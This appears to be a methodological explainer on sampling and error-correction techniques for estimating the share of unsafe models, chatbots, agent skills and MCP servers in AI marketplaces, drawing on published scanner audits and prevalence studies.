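Running only one test in the head is unwise, even though the formula produces that allocation. The formula requires each band's unsafe rate, which the audit is meant to estimate, so the auditor has to start from a guess or a small pilot. If attackers have moved into the head since the pilot, one test will probably miss them. The auditor also can't estimate the variance within a band from one result. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2023), in *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints*, give this as a reason for setting a minimum sample in every stratum.

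The effect on exposure-weighted prevalence would be worse. The estimate would be 0.7% if the one sampled head listing is safe and 80.7% if it is unsafe. The estimates would average 1.5% over many audits, but no single audit would come close to the true value. Reserving at least 300 tests for the head widens the margin for listing prevalence only from ±0.76 to ±0.80. If ten head listings are unsafe, 300 tests have a 97% chance of finding at least one.

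For exposure-weighted prevalence, the auditor replaces each band's number of listings with its share of downloads. The formula then assigns 2,057 tests to the head, which has only 1,000 listings. The auditor tests all 1,000 and uses the same rule to split the remaining 2,000 tests into 1,403 for the middle and 597 for the tail. The margin is ±0.16 points.

Business surveys have long worked this way, because a few large firms account for much of an economy's output. *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) describes a "take-all" stratum of firms that the survey always includes and "take-some" strata from which it draws a random sample. A download-weighted audit can likewise include all of the most popular models and draw a random sample of the rest.

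With only maximums, the sample is easy to allocate by capping any stratum that has received more tests than it has listings, redistributing the surplus, and repeating until no stratum exceeds its maximum. Minimums complicate this because raising one stratum to its minimum leaves fewer tests for the others, so a stratum that had hit its maximum may no longer need all its listings tested. Wesołowski and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that recalculates the caps after each round of minimums, and proved that it finds the best allocation.

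### One sample for two targets

Many auditors will want both prevalences, and the best plan for one is poor for the other.

| Plan | Head | Middle | Tail | Margin for listing prevalence | Margin for exposure-weighted prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, by listings | 1 | 238 | 2,761 | ±0.76 | unusable |
| Neyman, by downloads | 1,000 | 1,403 | 597 | ±1.58 | ±0.16 |
| Average of the two | 500 | 821 | 1,679 | ±0.94 | ±0.53 |
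| Equal thirds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±1.22 | ±0.17 |
| Whole head, then mostly tail | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | ±1.00 | ±0.23 |

Averaging two plans is a standard compromise. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, by Rebecq and Merly-Alpa, studies mixtures of proportional allocation and an allocation chosen for a special purpose. In this marketplace, a plain average tests only half the head, which leaves a large error that testing the other half would remove. The last plan in the table does better. Equal thirds is also reasonable once the auditor applies the weights, despite the misleading 3.0%.

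A third aim is to report a separate rate for each band, but Neyman allocation can leave some strata with very imprecise estimates. Hidiroglou describes Michael Bankier's 1988 "power allocation", which raises each stratum's size to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing the sample. A power of 1 gives Neyman's result, and 0 gives roughly equal relative precision in every stratum. Bankier recommended 0.3 or 0.5.

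All these plans assume that every test costs the same. The course text *Stratification* shows that if costs differ, the best sample size for each stratum is proportional to *N*ₕ*S*ₕ divided by the square root of the cost per test. Suppose most popular models have a hosted version that the auditor can query immediately, while tail models must be downloaded and run at four times the cost. Relative to the other models, the auditor should then test tail models at half the rate that Neyman's formula gives.

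### What to stratify by

Auditors estimating exposure-weighted prevalence would naturally group listings by popularity, but they can also group them by age, publisher, base model or predicted risk. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million Hugging Face models, describes the information the site provides for every model, including its author, downloads, likes, task, software library, creation date and tags.

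A poor choice of strata does not bias the estimate if the auditor fixes the strata before drawing the sample and weights each listing according to its actual chance of selection. Kalton and colleagues explain that proportional allocation, which gives each stratum the same share of the sample as of the population, cannot lose precision when strata are large. It improves precision when unsafe rates differ between strata. Sampling some strata more heavily than others produces the larger gains and losses.

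Dividing the sample by popularity lets an auditor test the listings that get most of the use, but it is unreliable when the usage counts are old or manipulated. Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, warn that developers can inflate their chatbots' conversation counts. If an inflated count puts a chatbot in the wrong popularity band, the estimate loses some precision. If the auditor also uses that count to weight the result, the estimate is wrong because it includes use that never happened. Counts also go out of date quickly. The chatbots in their sample had 2.5 million conversations in the original data and 18 million when the team updated it, even though some of the chatbots had disappeared.

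Dividing by **age** helps when new uploads differ from old ones, as with the sharp rise in uncensored models after November 2025. However, the date is when someone created the repository, and its owner may have replaced the files since. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that every Hugging Face model created before a certain day carries that day's date, so an auditor cannot divide the oldest models by age.

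Stratifying by publisher suits a marketplace with a few very prolific accounts. The auditor can sample each of those accounts separately and put all other publishers in one large stratum. This helps little if attackers open new accounts faster than the auditor can update the strata.

**Base model** strata are useful if safety depends mainly on the model that a developer started from. They fail when uploaders omit the base model or name the wrong one, and the base model is a poor guide to the safety of models whose makers have removed the safeguards. Listings with no stated base model need their own stratum, since dropping them would make the sampling frame incomplete.

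Dividing the sample by **predicted risk** offers the largest gain when unsafe listings are rare. The prediction can be a scanner's score or whether a name matches a list of keywords. Sampling the suspicious group heavily finds more unsafe listings for the same number of tests. But an auditor may then neglect the group that looks safe, where missing a few unsafe listings in the sample can leave thousands out of the estimate.

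Stratifying by several variables at once soon produces too many strata. In *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*, Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024) proposed stratifying models by the combination of domain (such as language or audio), file size quartile and popularity quartile. Their five example domains would make 80 strata. A sample of 3,000 would average fewer than 38 models in each, and at a prevalence of 2% most strata would contain one unsafe model or none. The overall estimate would be sound, but the results for individual strata would be mostly noise.

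### Sampling in proportion to use

An auditor can also sample without bands, giving each listing a chance of selection proportional to its downloads. A model with 2% of all downloads then has a 2% chance of being picked on each draw. The share of draws that land on unsafe listings estimates exposure-weighted prevalence with no further weighting.

In the invented marketplace, 3,000 such draws would give a margin of ±0.43 points, wider than the ±0.16 of the best stratified plan, partly because many draws repeat. About 2,400 would be from the 1,000 head listings, and the whole sample would contain only about 1,500 different listings. The auditor has to test each listing only once, so this design requires about half as many tests as draws.

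The auditor can also combine the two methods by testing the whole head and drawing the other 2,000 tests in proportion to downloads. This again gives a margin of ±0.16, but without the unrealistic assumption that downloads are even within the middle and the tail.

Sampling by use is a poor way to estimate listing prevalence. Only about 150 of the 3,000 draws would fall in the tail, which has 90% of the listings, and a listing with no downloads could never be selected.

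### Adding a risk score

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses both popularity and predicted risk to choose which posts to check. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had run daily for more than a year. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the system estimates the share of each day's views that went to posts breaking a given policy (exposure-weighted prevalence).

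Every post with at least one view that day receives a sampling weight

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

Here *C* is the number of views and *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's moderation models. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect selection, and ε is a small positive number. A post's chance of selection on each draw, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. (These weights raise a post's chance of selection, so they work in the opposite direction to the weights that correct the estimate afterwards.)

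With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the system samples in proportion to views. Pinterest normally sets both to 1. A post with 10,000 views and a risk score of 0.01 then has a weight of about 100, while one with 1,000 views and a score of 0.5 has a weight of about 500. The second post is about five times as likely to be drawn, despite having a tenth of the views.

The floor, ε, gives every post some chance of being sampled, however low its score. But in Pinterest's simulations ε was only one in a million, so a post with a score near zero would almost never enter a sample of 10,000, and if it did, it could dominate the estimate. An auditor who doubts the score should therefore set a higher floor. Posts with no score, which are often new, receive a substitute such as the day's median.

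To remove the effect of the uneven selection, the estimator divides each draw by its selection probability:

estimated prevalence = Σ(*C* × *Y* / *p*) / Σ(*C* / *p*)

*Y* is 1 for a violating post and 0 for any other, and both sums run over the sample. The numerator estimates views of violating posts and the denominator estimates all views, so this is called a ratio estimator. With Pinterest's usual settings, *C*/*p* is proportional to 1/(*s* + ε), so a draw with a score of 0.01 counts about 50 times as much as one with a score of 0.5.

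Such uneven weights reduce precision. A common measure of the loss is Leslie Kish's effective sample size, (Σ*a*)²/Σ*a*², where *a* is each draw's *C*/*p*. A sample of 100 draws has an effective size of 100 if all the weights are equal, but only about 4 if 99 draws have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 100.

Dobi and colleagues tested the trade-off on an artificial population of 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% broke the rule. Violating posts had an average risk score of 0.8 and the others 0.2. The team ran 500 simulated audits per setting, drawing 10,000 posts in each. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the draws. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts broke the rule, but the interval was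 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because the effective sample size had fallen to about 1% of the draws and each result depended on a few posts with huge weights.

In production, the risk score raised the violating share of the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. A larger violating share doesn't necessarily improve the estimate, however. In the simulation, γ = 4 yielded about 40 times as many violating posts as sampling by views but a worse estimate than γ = 1. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalences confidential, so outsiders can't check how much precision the score added in production.

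Most audits of AI models also could not test on this scale. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in each of those areas, and labelling a picture takes much less work than installing and querying a model.

### Why a bad score costs precision

An auditor may hesitate to let a flawed scanner influence the sample. An example shows the effect of the flaw. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000,000 listings, 10,000 of them unsafe, and a scanner flags 100,000. The auditor tests 1,000 flagged listings and 900 unflagged ones. Each flagged listing in the sample represents 100 in the marketplace, and each unflagged listing represents 1,000.

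If the scanner is good and has flagged 8,000 of the unsafe listings, the auditor should find about 80 unsafe listings in the flagged group and 2 in the other:

(80 × 100) + (2 × 1,000) = 10,000

If the scanner is useless and flags at random, it has flagged only 1,000 of the unsafe listings. The auditor should find about 10 in the flagged group and 9 in the other:

(10 × 100) + (9 × 1,000) = 10,000

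Both estimates are right on average, because the weights depend on how the auditor drew the sample, not on whether the scanner was correct. The margin of error is ±0.32 points with the good scanner and ±0.59 with the useless one. A simple random sample of 1,900 would give ±0.45, so using a useless score to draw the sample makes the estimate less precise than using no score.

Skipping the unflagged listings would bias the estimate downward. With a true prevalence of 1%, an auditor who assumed those listings were all safe would report 0.8% with the good scanner and 0.1% with the useless one, and could not detect the error from the sample.

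Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern when they made their simulated score worse at separating violating posts from the rest. The average error stayed within 0.3% of the true prevalence, but the interval widened by 27% with a moderately degraded score and by 63% with a severely degraded one. The interval widened because the sample contained fewer violating posts. The effective sample size hardly changed, because the weights had not become more uneven, so an auditor should also track the number of unsafe deployments found.

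Weighting keeps the estimate unbiased only if the auditor records the selection probabilities at the time of the draw and keeps the score out of the judgement of what is unsafe. A reviewer who sees that a scanner flagged a model may be more likely to call it unsafe, and weighting cannot correct errors in the labels. An unbiased estimate is also correct only on average over many samples. In the γ = 4 simulation, the results varied so much that the mean estimate over 500 audits was still 7.5% too high. When Pinterest updates its risk model, it runs the measurement with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error.

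### How studies of AI marketplaces have sampled

Few studies of AI marketplaces use sampling weights. For *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), Wei, Xue and their co-workers divided a list of 100,000 custom chatbots into three tiers: those with more than 1,000 conversations, those with 100 to 1,000, and those with fewer than 100. They then randomly selected a total of 10,000 from the three tiers to get a "balanced distribution". Their account of the sampling doesn't give the size of each tier or the number drawn from it.

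Without those numbers, a reader cannot treat the pooled rate as a prevalence. The pooled rate estimates listing prevalence on the list if the team drew from each tier in proportion to its size, but if it drew equal numbers, the rate has the same problem as the 3.0% in the invented marketplace. Separate rates for the three tiers would help even without the tier sizes, because any weighted average lies between the lowest and highest rates. If the rates were 40%, 45% and 50%, the overall rate would be between 40% and 50% whatever the tier sizes.

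Ogundoyin and colleagues used a simpler design that is easier to interpret. They took a random sample of about 5% of the 349,000 custom chatbots that an earlier web crawl had found. Of the 16,717 selected, 1,813 were no longer accessible, and they tested the remaining 14,904. They divided these into popularity tiers only after drawing the sample. Every chatbot on the list had the same chance of selection, so the pooled rate needs no weights. This rate estimates listing prevalence, not exposure-weighted prevalence, among chatbots that the crawl had found by March 2024 and were still accessible when tested. Sampling error would be at most ±0.8 percentage points.

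The 1,813 losses were about 11% of the sample. To complete 3,000 tests from a list with the same share of dead entries, an auditor would need to draw about 3,365 entries.

Castaño and colleagues' scheme for Hugging Face uses proportional allocation, so a pooled rate from it would also be a fair estimate of listing prevalence, but a poor basis for estimating exposure-weighted prevalence. In August 2026, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so more than two fifths of the top quarter by downloads would be models that hardly anyone had used. A proportional sample of 3,000 would contain about three of the most popular 0.1% of models. Those three would matter less for the scheme's purpose, which was to study matters such as maintenance and carbon emissions across many kinds of model.

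### When unsafe listings share a publisher

The formulas so far apply when the auditor draws listings one at a time. It is often easier to draw publishers and test several listings from each, since one publisher's listings tend to have similar files and instructions. But because of that similarity, each extra test of the same publisher's listings reveals less.

The loss depends on how many listings the auditor tests per publisher, *m*, and on the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. This is 0 if two listings from one publisher are no more alike in safety than any other two, and 1 if a publisher's listings are always all safe or all unsafe. The design effect is

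1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose an auditor tests 20 skills from each of 150 publishers, or 3,000 skills, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + (19 × 0.3) = 6.7, so the sample gives about as much precision as 450 independent tests. At a prevalence of 5%, the margin of error is ±2.0 points, compared with ±0.8 for 3,000 independent tests. Testing 3 skills from each of 1,000 publishers also takes 3,000 tests, but the design effect is only 1.6 and the margin ±1.0. If ρ were 1, the first plan would give only as much precision as 150 independent tests, one per publisher. *The Design Effect*, a PlasmoGenEpi software guide, notes that a design effect applies only to a particular sample size per cluster. An auditor planning from an earlier study should use that study's ρ to recalculate the design effect.

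Malicious agent skills appear to be strongly clustered by source. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, two of which had published 569 (81%). This probably overstates the clustering, because the team searched for further skills by accounts already known to be malicious. But other papers also report clustering. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from 98,380 skills, confirmed 157 as malicious and attributed 54.1% of the activity to a single actor. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that one campaign had planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry.

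Account names do not always reveal such clusters. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats to agent skills, found that attackers often upload many malicious skills at once and republish the same skill under new authors. An auditor who groups skills only by account would treat the copies as independent and report too narrow a margin of error. Also grouping skills with near-identical content would catch some of these copies.

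A simple random sample of listings remains valid even when many of the malicious ones come from the same source. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among ClawHub's 2,857 and traced 335 of them to one operation. A random sample of 300 would have contained about 36 malicious skills, about 35 of them from that operation, and the usual margin of error would have been correct for the registry on that day. The sample would be much less useful for judging how well the registry stops attackers in general, because nearly all the malicious skills came from a single attacker.

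Following up on a discovery can bias the estimate, though. Suppose the auditor of those 300 skills recognised the operation, also tested its other 300 skills, and found them all malicious. The pooled result would be 336 malicious skills out of 600, or 56%, when the true figure was 11.9%. The extra tests are useful for deciding what to remove, but the prevalence estimate should exclude them.

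## Correcting for tests that make mistakes

Published rates of unsafe agent skills differ by a factor of more than twenty. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) reports that the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) classified 338 of 6,309 listings (5.4%) as malicious or suspicious. In *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026), four scanners flagged between 16.7% and 41.9% of the ClawHub skills they checked.

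Some of this spread comes from different definitions of "unsafe", and some from tests that give wrong answers. An auditor can settle the definition by writing a rule, but has to measure a test's errors before correcting for them.

### Different rules and different errors

Snyk's 1.9% is a minimum, because the team counted a skill as malicious only after checking it by hand and did not have time to check every flagged skill. Its scanner found a critical-level issue in 534 skills (13.4%). Pandey and colleagues' 5.4% includes every listing to which their model gave a threat score of at least 0.50. About a third of the listings with any threat signal were offensive security tools published openly as skills, so not counting such tools would lower the 5.4% to nearer 4%.

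How a study treats the label "suspicious" can matter even more. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) collected the labels that ClawHub's three scanners had given its listings by June 2026. The scanner based on a large language model (LLM) had labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious. By this scanner's labels, the share of unsafe listings is more than a third if "suspicious" counts as unsafe and practically zero if it doesn't.

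Scanners also disagree about the same skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the marketplace Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five. On ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang found that the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all of them had checked. Disagreement doesn't show which scanner is wrong, since one may check for malware and another for careless handling of passwords.

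Even a single scanner's rate can change sharply. In data that Holzbauer and colleagues collected in March 2026, VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines, had flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had checked. The rate was about 8% in June, based on Xiong and Zhang's counts. The registry nearly doubled in size in between, and the two teams may have counted different VirusTotal labels as flags, so the drop is not evidence that ClawHub became safer.

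Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that most flags were false alarms. They drew a random sample of skills that two scanners had both flagged and used a language model to compare each one with the code and documentation in its GitHub repository. Of 2,887 skills, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is a share of flagged skills, not the prevalence among all skills, and it excludes ClawHub, whose skills have no such repository. A skill also counted as suspicious only if the repository around it did, so the method would miss a malicious skill in an otherwise legitimate project. Two reviewers read 18 of the repositories and judged them all benign, but with a sample that small, up to 15% of the flagged skills could still be malicious.

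### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It works backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence that would have produced it. If *P* is the true prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the test flags a share *Se* of the unsafe items and a share 1 − *Sp* of the safe ones. The flagged share *F* is therefore

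*F* = *P* × *Se* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Collecting the terms that contain *P* gives *F* = *P* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), and solving for *P* gives the correction:

*P* = (*F* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the hypothetical marketplace of one million listings, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flagged 9.08% of listings. The correction gives (0.0908 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0408 / 0.85 = 0.048, which matches the true prevalence of 4.8%.

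The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test that flags safe and unsafe items equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a weak test magnifies every error in the numerator.

When safe listings greatly outnumber unsafe ones, most of those errors come from specificity. If the auditor's figure for specificity is off by one percentage point, the corrected estimate moves by (1 − *P*)/J, or 1.1 points. The same error in sensitivity moves it by *P*/J, or 0.06 points.

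The raw flagged share can be too high or too low, because false alarms raise it and missed items lower it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the prevalence at which the two errors cancel. For this test, that prevalence is one third. The raw share overstates prevalence when the true value is below one third and understates it when the true value is above.

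### An audit of ClawHub's scanners

Few developers have measured their scanners' error rates in a way that an auditor can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But they had found those skills by checking what their own detectors flagged, so the test could not include a skill that every detector missed. The detectors raised no false alarms on the 100 most used skills at Skills.sh. That result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3% among popular skills and is weak evidence about the rate among obscure ones.

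Xiong and Zhang built a reference standard separately from the scanners. They had an archive of ClawHub's files from March 2026 and kept only listings whose latest version in June matched the archived copy file for file. That left a pool of 276 out of 61,990, of which at least one scanner had flagged 122. They sampled 80 of the flagged listings and 100 of the other 154. Two reviewers with experience in software security labelled all 180 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases on which they differed. They judged that 69 deserved a flag. Weighting each case by the number of listings it represented in the pool gave these rates:

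| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-based | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Among the listings that no scanner had flagged, 24.16% by weight deserved a flag. The published rates imply that about 39% of the whole pool did. They also imply that combining the scanners would not help much. Flagging every listing that any of the three scanners flags would raise sensitivity only from 61% to about 65% and lower specificity from 81% to about 69%.

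Suppose an auditor runs the LLM-based scanner on a registry where 5% of listings deserve a flag, and its error rates are the same there. It flags

(0.05 × 61.06%) + (0.95 × 18.72%) = 3.05% + 17.78% = 20.8%

so 85% of its flags are false alarms. The correction turns 20.8% back into 5% if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. However, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 76.07% to 86.71%. At the bottom of that range, the corrected estimate is −8.3%, and at the top it is 15.8%. Moving sensitivity across its own interval, from 52.86% to 70.17%, changes the estimate only from 6.2% to 4.1%. With 180 labelled cases, the auditor can't tell whether the registry has no unsafe listings or nearly one in six.

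A negative estimate means the scanner flagged fewer items than its assumed false-alarm rate would produce if every item were safe. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero, which is reasonable for reporting, but an auditor should also ask whether the assumed false-alarm rate is wrong for the population being tested.

VirusTotal's error rates in the audit pool cannot be its error rates across the ClawHub registry. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of the registry in June, but the audit estimates its false-alarm rate at 15.5%, and even the low end of the interval is 12.3%. The correction therefore gives a negative prevalence. There is little reason to expect the error rates to match, because the pool holds 0.4% of the listings, and every listing in it had existed since March without any change to its files.

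The reviewers' "flag" was also much broader than "malicious". It covered any definite concern that warranted human review, including risks to privacy or money, so a quarter of unflagged skills can merit a second look even if almost none are attacks. This helps explain an apparent conflict with Pandey and colleagues, who drew 140 listings at random from those their scan had labelled benign, read every file and found no missed threat. Their result puts the upper limit on the share of missed threats among such listings at about 2.1%.

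Based on that random check, at most about 125 of the 5,971 listings labelled benign were missed threats, so prevalence under the team's rule was probably no higher than 7.3%, compared with the 5.4% that the scan flagged. The available results give no lower limit, because reviewers had not finished checking the flagged listings and the team does not report precision. Some of the 338 verdicts also depended on chance. When the team scanned 89 listings again, 84% received the same verdict, and about 2% of the benign labels changed to flagged. If 2% of all the benign labels changed in this way, a second scan would flag about 120 listings that the first had passed.

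### What a correction for precision leaves out

An auditor can also correct a flagged share without knowing sensitivity or specificity. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers in the official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for 31 patterns associated with security weaknesses. The scan flagged a high-severity problem in 11.14% of servers. Kraishan labelled 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes, to estimate each class's precision, then multiplied each class's rate by its precision.

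Correction lowered the estimated share of servers open to the network without authentication from 9.57% to 6.83%, because only 30 of the 42 labelled findings were real. The estimate for command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server, fell from 1.06% to 0.18%, because only 7 were real. Combining the corrected high-severity classes gives about 7.6%.

The method has the advantage that the labels come from the audit's own flags, and the result can't be negative. One difficulty is that Kraishan measured precision per finding and applied it per server. The scan produced more than two findings for each affected server, and a server needs only one real finding to count, so the correction may remove too much. The larger difficulty is that precision accounts only for false alarms. The full relation is

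prevalence = (flagged share × precision) + (unflagged share × miss rate)

where the miss rate is the share of unflagged items that are in fact unsafe. Kraishan leaves out the second term and describes the corrected rates as lower bounds, on the grounds that the miss rate is small. Of 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, 2 contained a real problem. That is a miss rate of 1.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 5.9%.

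Kraishan does not explain how those 120 files were chosen. The scan covered 248,817 files and produced 4,719 findings, so at least 244,000 files had none. If the 120 files were a random sample, a miss rate of 1.7% would mean about 4,100 files with undetected problems, with an interval of 1,200 to 14,400. At the overall precision of 56%, only about 2,600 of the scanner's findings were real, so it may well have missed more problems than it found.

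The effect on prevalence depends on how the missed problems are spread across repositories, which had an average of 19 files each in the scan. If the problems were scattered evenly, about 27% of repositories would contain at least one. If each affected repository had ten, the share would be about 3%. Both missed problems were cases of token passthrough, in which a server forwards a user's credentials to another service. Kraishan classes this as high severity, and the scanner had found it in only 0.68% of servers. If Kraishan picked files that seemed likely to contain problems, the miss rate across all files would be lower and these projections would be too high.

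The census also reports recall (sensitivity) of 0.94 to 1.00 within the labelled sample. For token passthrough, the sample contained 33 real findings and 2 missed problems, which gives 33/35, or 94%. But the sample included 42 findings from a class that appeared in 98 servers, so each labelled finding represents two or three others. It included only 120 of some 244,000 unflagged files, so each of those files represents about 2,000.

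With those weights, there would be about 77 servers with a real finding and 4,100 files with a missed one. Recall would be about 2%, or 6% at the low end of the interval for missed files. This estimate is rough because it compares servers with files and assumes a random draw. Kraishan acknowledges that the labelled sample cannot establish recall for the whole population.

To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged files and find no problems. Even then, up to 244 bad files could remain. It's better to sample whole servers and read all their files, as Pandey and colleagues did with skills, because the result then applies directly to the unit the audit counts.

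### Prediction-powered estimation

The Rogan-Gladen correction can use error rates from an earlier study. An auditor who can afford human labels for the population being audited has a more precise option, which statisticians have recently studied for LLM judges, language models that grade outputs in place of people. In prediction-powered estimation, the auditor runs the scanner on every item, has people label a random subset, and subtracts the scanner's average error in that subset:

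estimate = flagged share of all items − (flagged share of subset − unsafe share of subset)

Suppose the scanner flags 20.8% of a marketplace. In a random subset of 2,000 listings it flags 21.3%, and people find that 5.2% are unsafe. The scanner's average error is 16.1 points, so the estimate is 4.7%. The auditor never has to calculate sensitivity or specificity, and the estimate is right on average however often the scanner errs, provided that the subset is random and the human labels are correct. (Repeated tests can sometimes stand in for a reference standard.)

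A tuned version, called PPI++, adjusts how much the scanner contributes:

estimate = unsafe share of subset + λ × (flagged share of all items − flagged share of subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the scanner. The auditor chooses the value that minimizes the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, no standard estimator using the same data has a smaller variance than the tuned version. Under those conditions, the tuned version is equivalent to estimating precision and the miss rate from the labelled subset and substituting them into the full relation above, so the census used half of the best available estimator. They also proved that even the basic version has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect test that does better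 than chance.

The variance formulas from Chen and colleagues show how much a scanner improves the precision of the estimate. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a very large marketplace where 5% of listings are unsafe, the scanner has checked every listing, and people have labelled 2,000 of them.

| Scanner (sensitivity / specificity) | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned version | Labels split by verdict |
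|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61.06% / 81.28% (ClawHub's LLM scanner) | ±0.96 | ±4.09 | ±1.82 | ±0.93 | ±0.86 |
| 90% / 95% | ±0.96 | ±1.15 | ±0.99 | ±0.73 | ±0.50 |
| 95% / 99.5% | ±0.96 | ±0.39 | ±0.37 | ±0.36 | ±0.28 |

With the ClawHub scanner's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen margin is four times as wide as the margin from the human labels alone. The tuned version sets λ to about 0.12 and gains almost nothing over them. The 90%/95% scanner makes 2,000 labels as informative as about 3,400 would be alone, and the 95%/99.5% scanner makes them as informative as about 14,000.

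In the last column, the auditor treats flagged and unflagged listings as two strata and divides the labels between them by Neyman's rule. With the 90%/95% scanner, about 800 labels go to flagged listings, which make up only 9% of the marketplace. This design is a simple case of sampling by a risk score.

Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same labels for a plain random sample. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can be more precise only if both are above about 85%. By their formula, both must be about 96% when 5% of items are unsafe, and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

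If an auditor does use Rogan-Gladen, the margin of error depends on the mix of safe and unsafe listings in the calibration set. At 5% prevalence and with the ClawHub scanner's error rates, the best mix is about 15 safe listings for every unsafe one, because specificity is the main source of error. A random sample comes close, at 19 to one. Splitting a set of 2,000 evenly would widen the margin from ±4.1 to ±5.4 points.

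Chen and colleagues found similar differences in real data. They took three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, each pair with 414 to 494 human votes, and used two language models as judges. They kept 10% of the votes as labels and estimated how often people preferred one chatbot to the other. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for the tuned version, 35 to 44 for the basic one and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. An interval 76 points wide is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 100, although no method could give a precise estimate from about 45 labels.

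### When error rates do not carry over

Rogan-Gladen remains useful when an auditor has to borrow labels. Suppose a developer calibrated the 90%/95% scanner on a benchmark in which half of the items were unsafe. The scanner flagged 47.5% of the benchmark, 2.5 points too few. On a marketplace with 5% unsafe listings, it flags 9.25%. A prediction-powered estimate based on the benchmark labels would add the 2.5 points and report 11.75%. Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 5%, because its correction depends only on how often the scanner flags safe items and unsafe items, whatever their proportions in the benchmark.

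Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They fixed the true prevalence at 50% in the population being measured and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased throughout.

It does so only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, and for agent skills they can be very different. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined malicious and benign skills from 13 public sources. A simple text classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign test skills from the sources it was trained on, but 62.4% of those from other sources. It still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from other sources.

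If an auditor ran this classifier on an unfamiliar marketplace where 5% of skills were malicious, it would flag 64% of all skills. Correcting for the 9.4% false-alarm rate and the 95.6% sensitivity would lower the estimate only to 63%. Human labels for a random subset of a few hundred skills would make the error obvious.

Existing scanners had different problems on the same unfamiliar sources. Cisco's scanner flagged only 2.5% of malicious skills and 1.1% of benign ones, giving a J of 0.014, so the correction would multiply any error in the flagged share by about 70. SkillFortify flagged 25.3% of malicious skills and 49.9% of benign ones. Its J is negative, so the skills it flagged were less likely to be malicious than those it did not flag. The scanners might do better with complete packages, since Wang and colleagues gave them only the skills' main instruction text.

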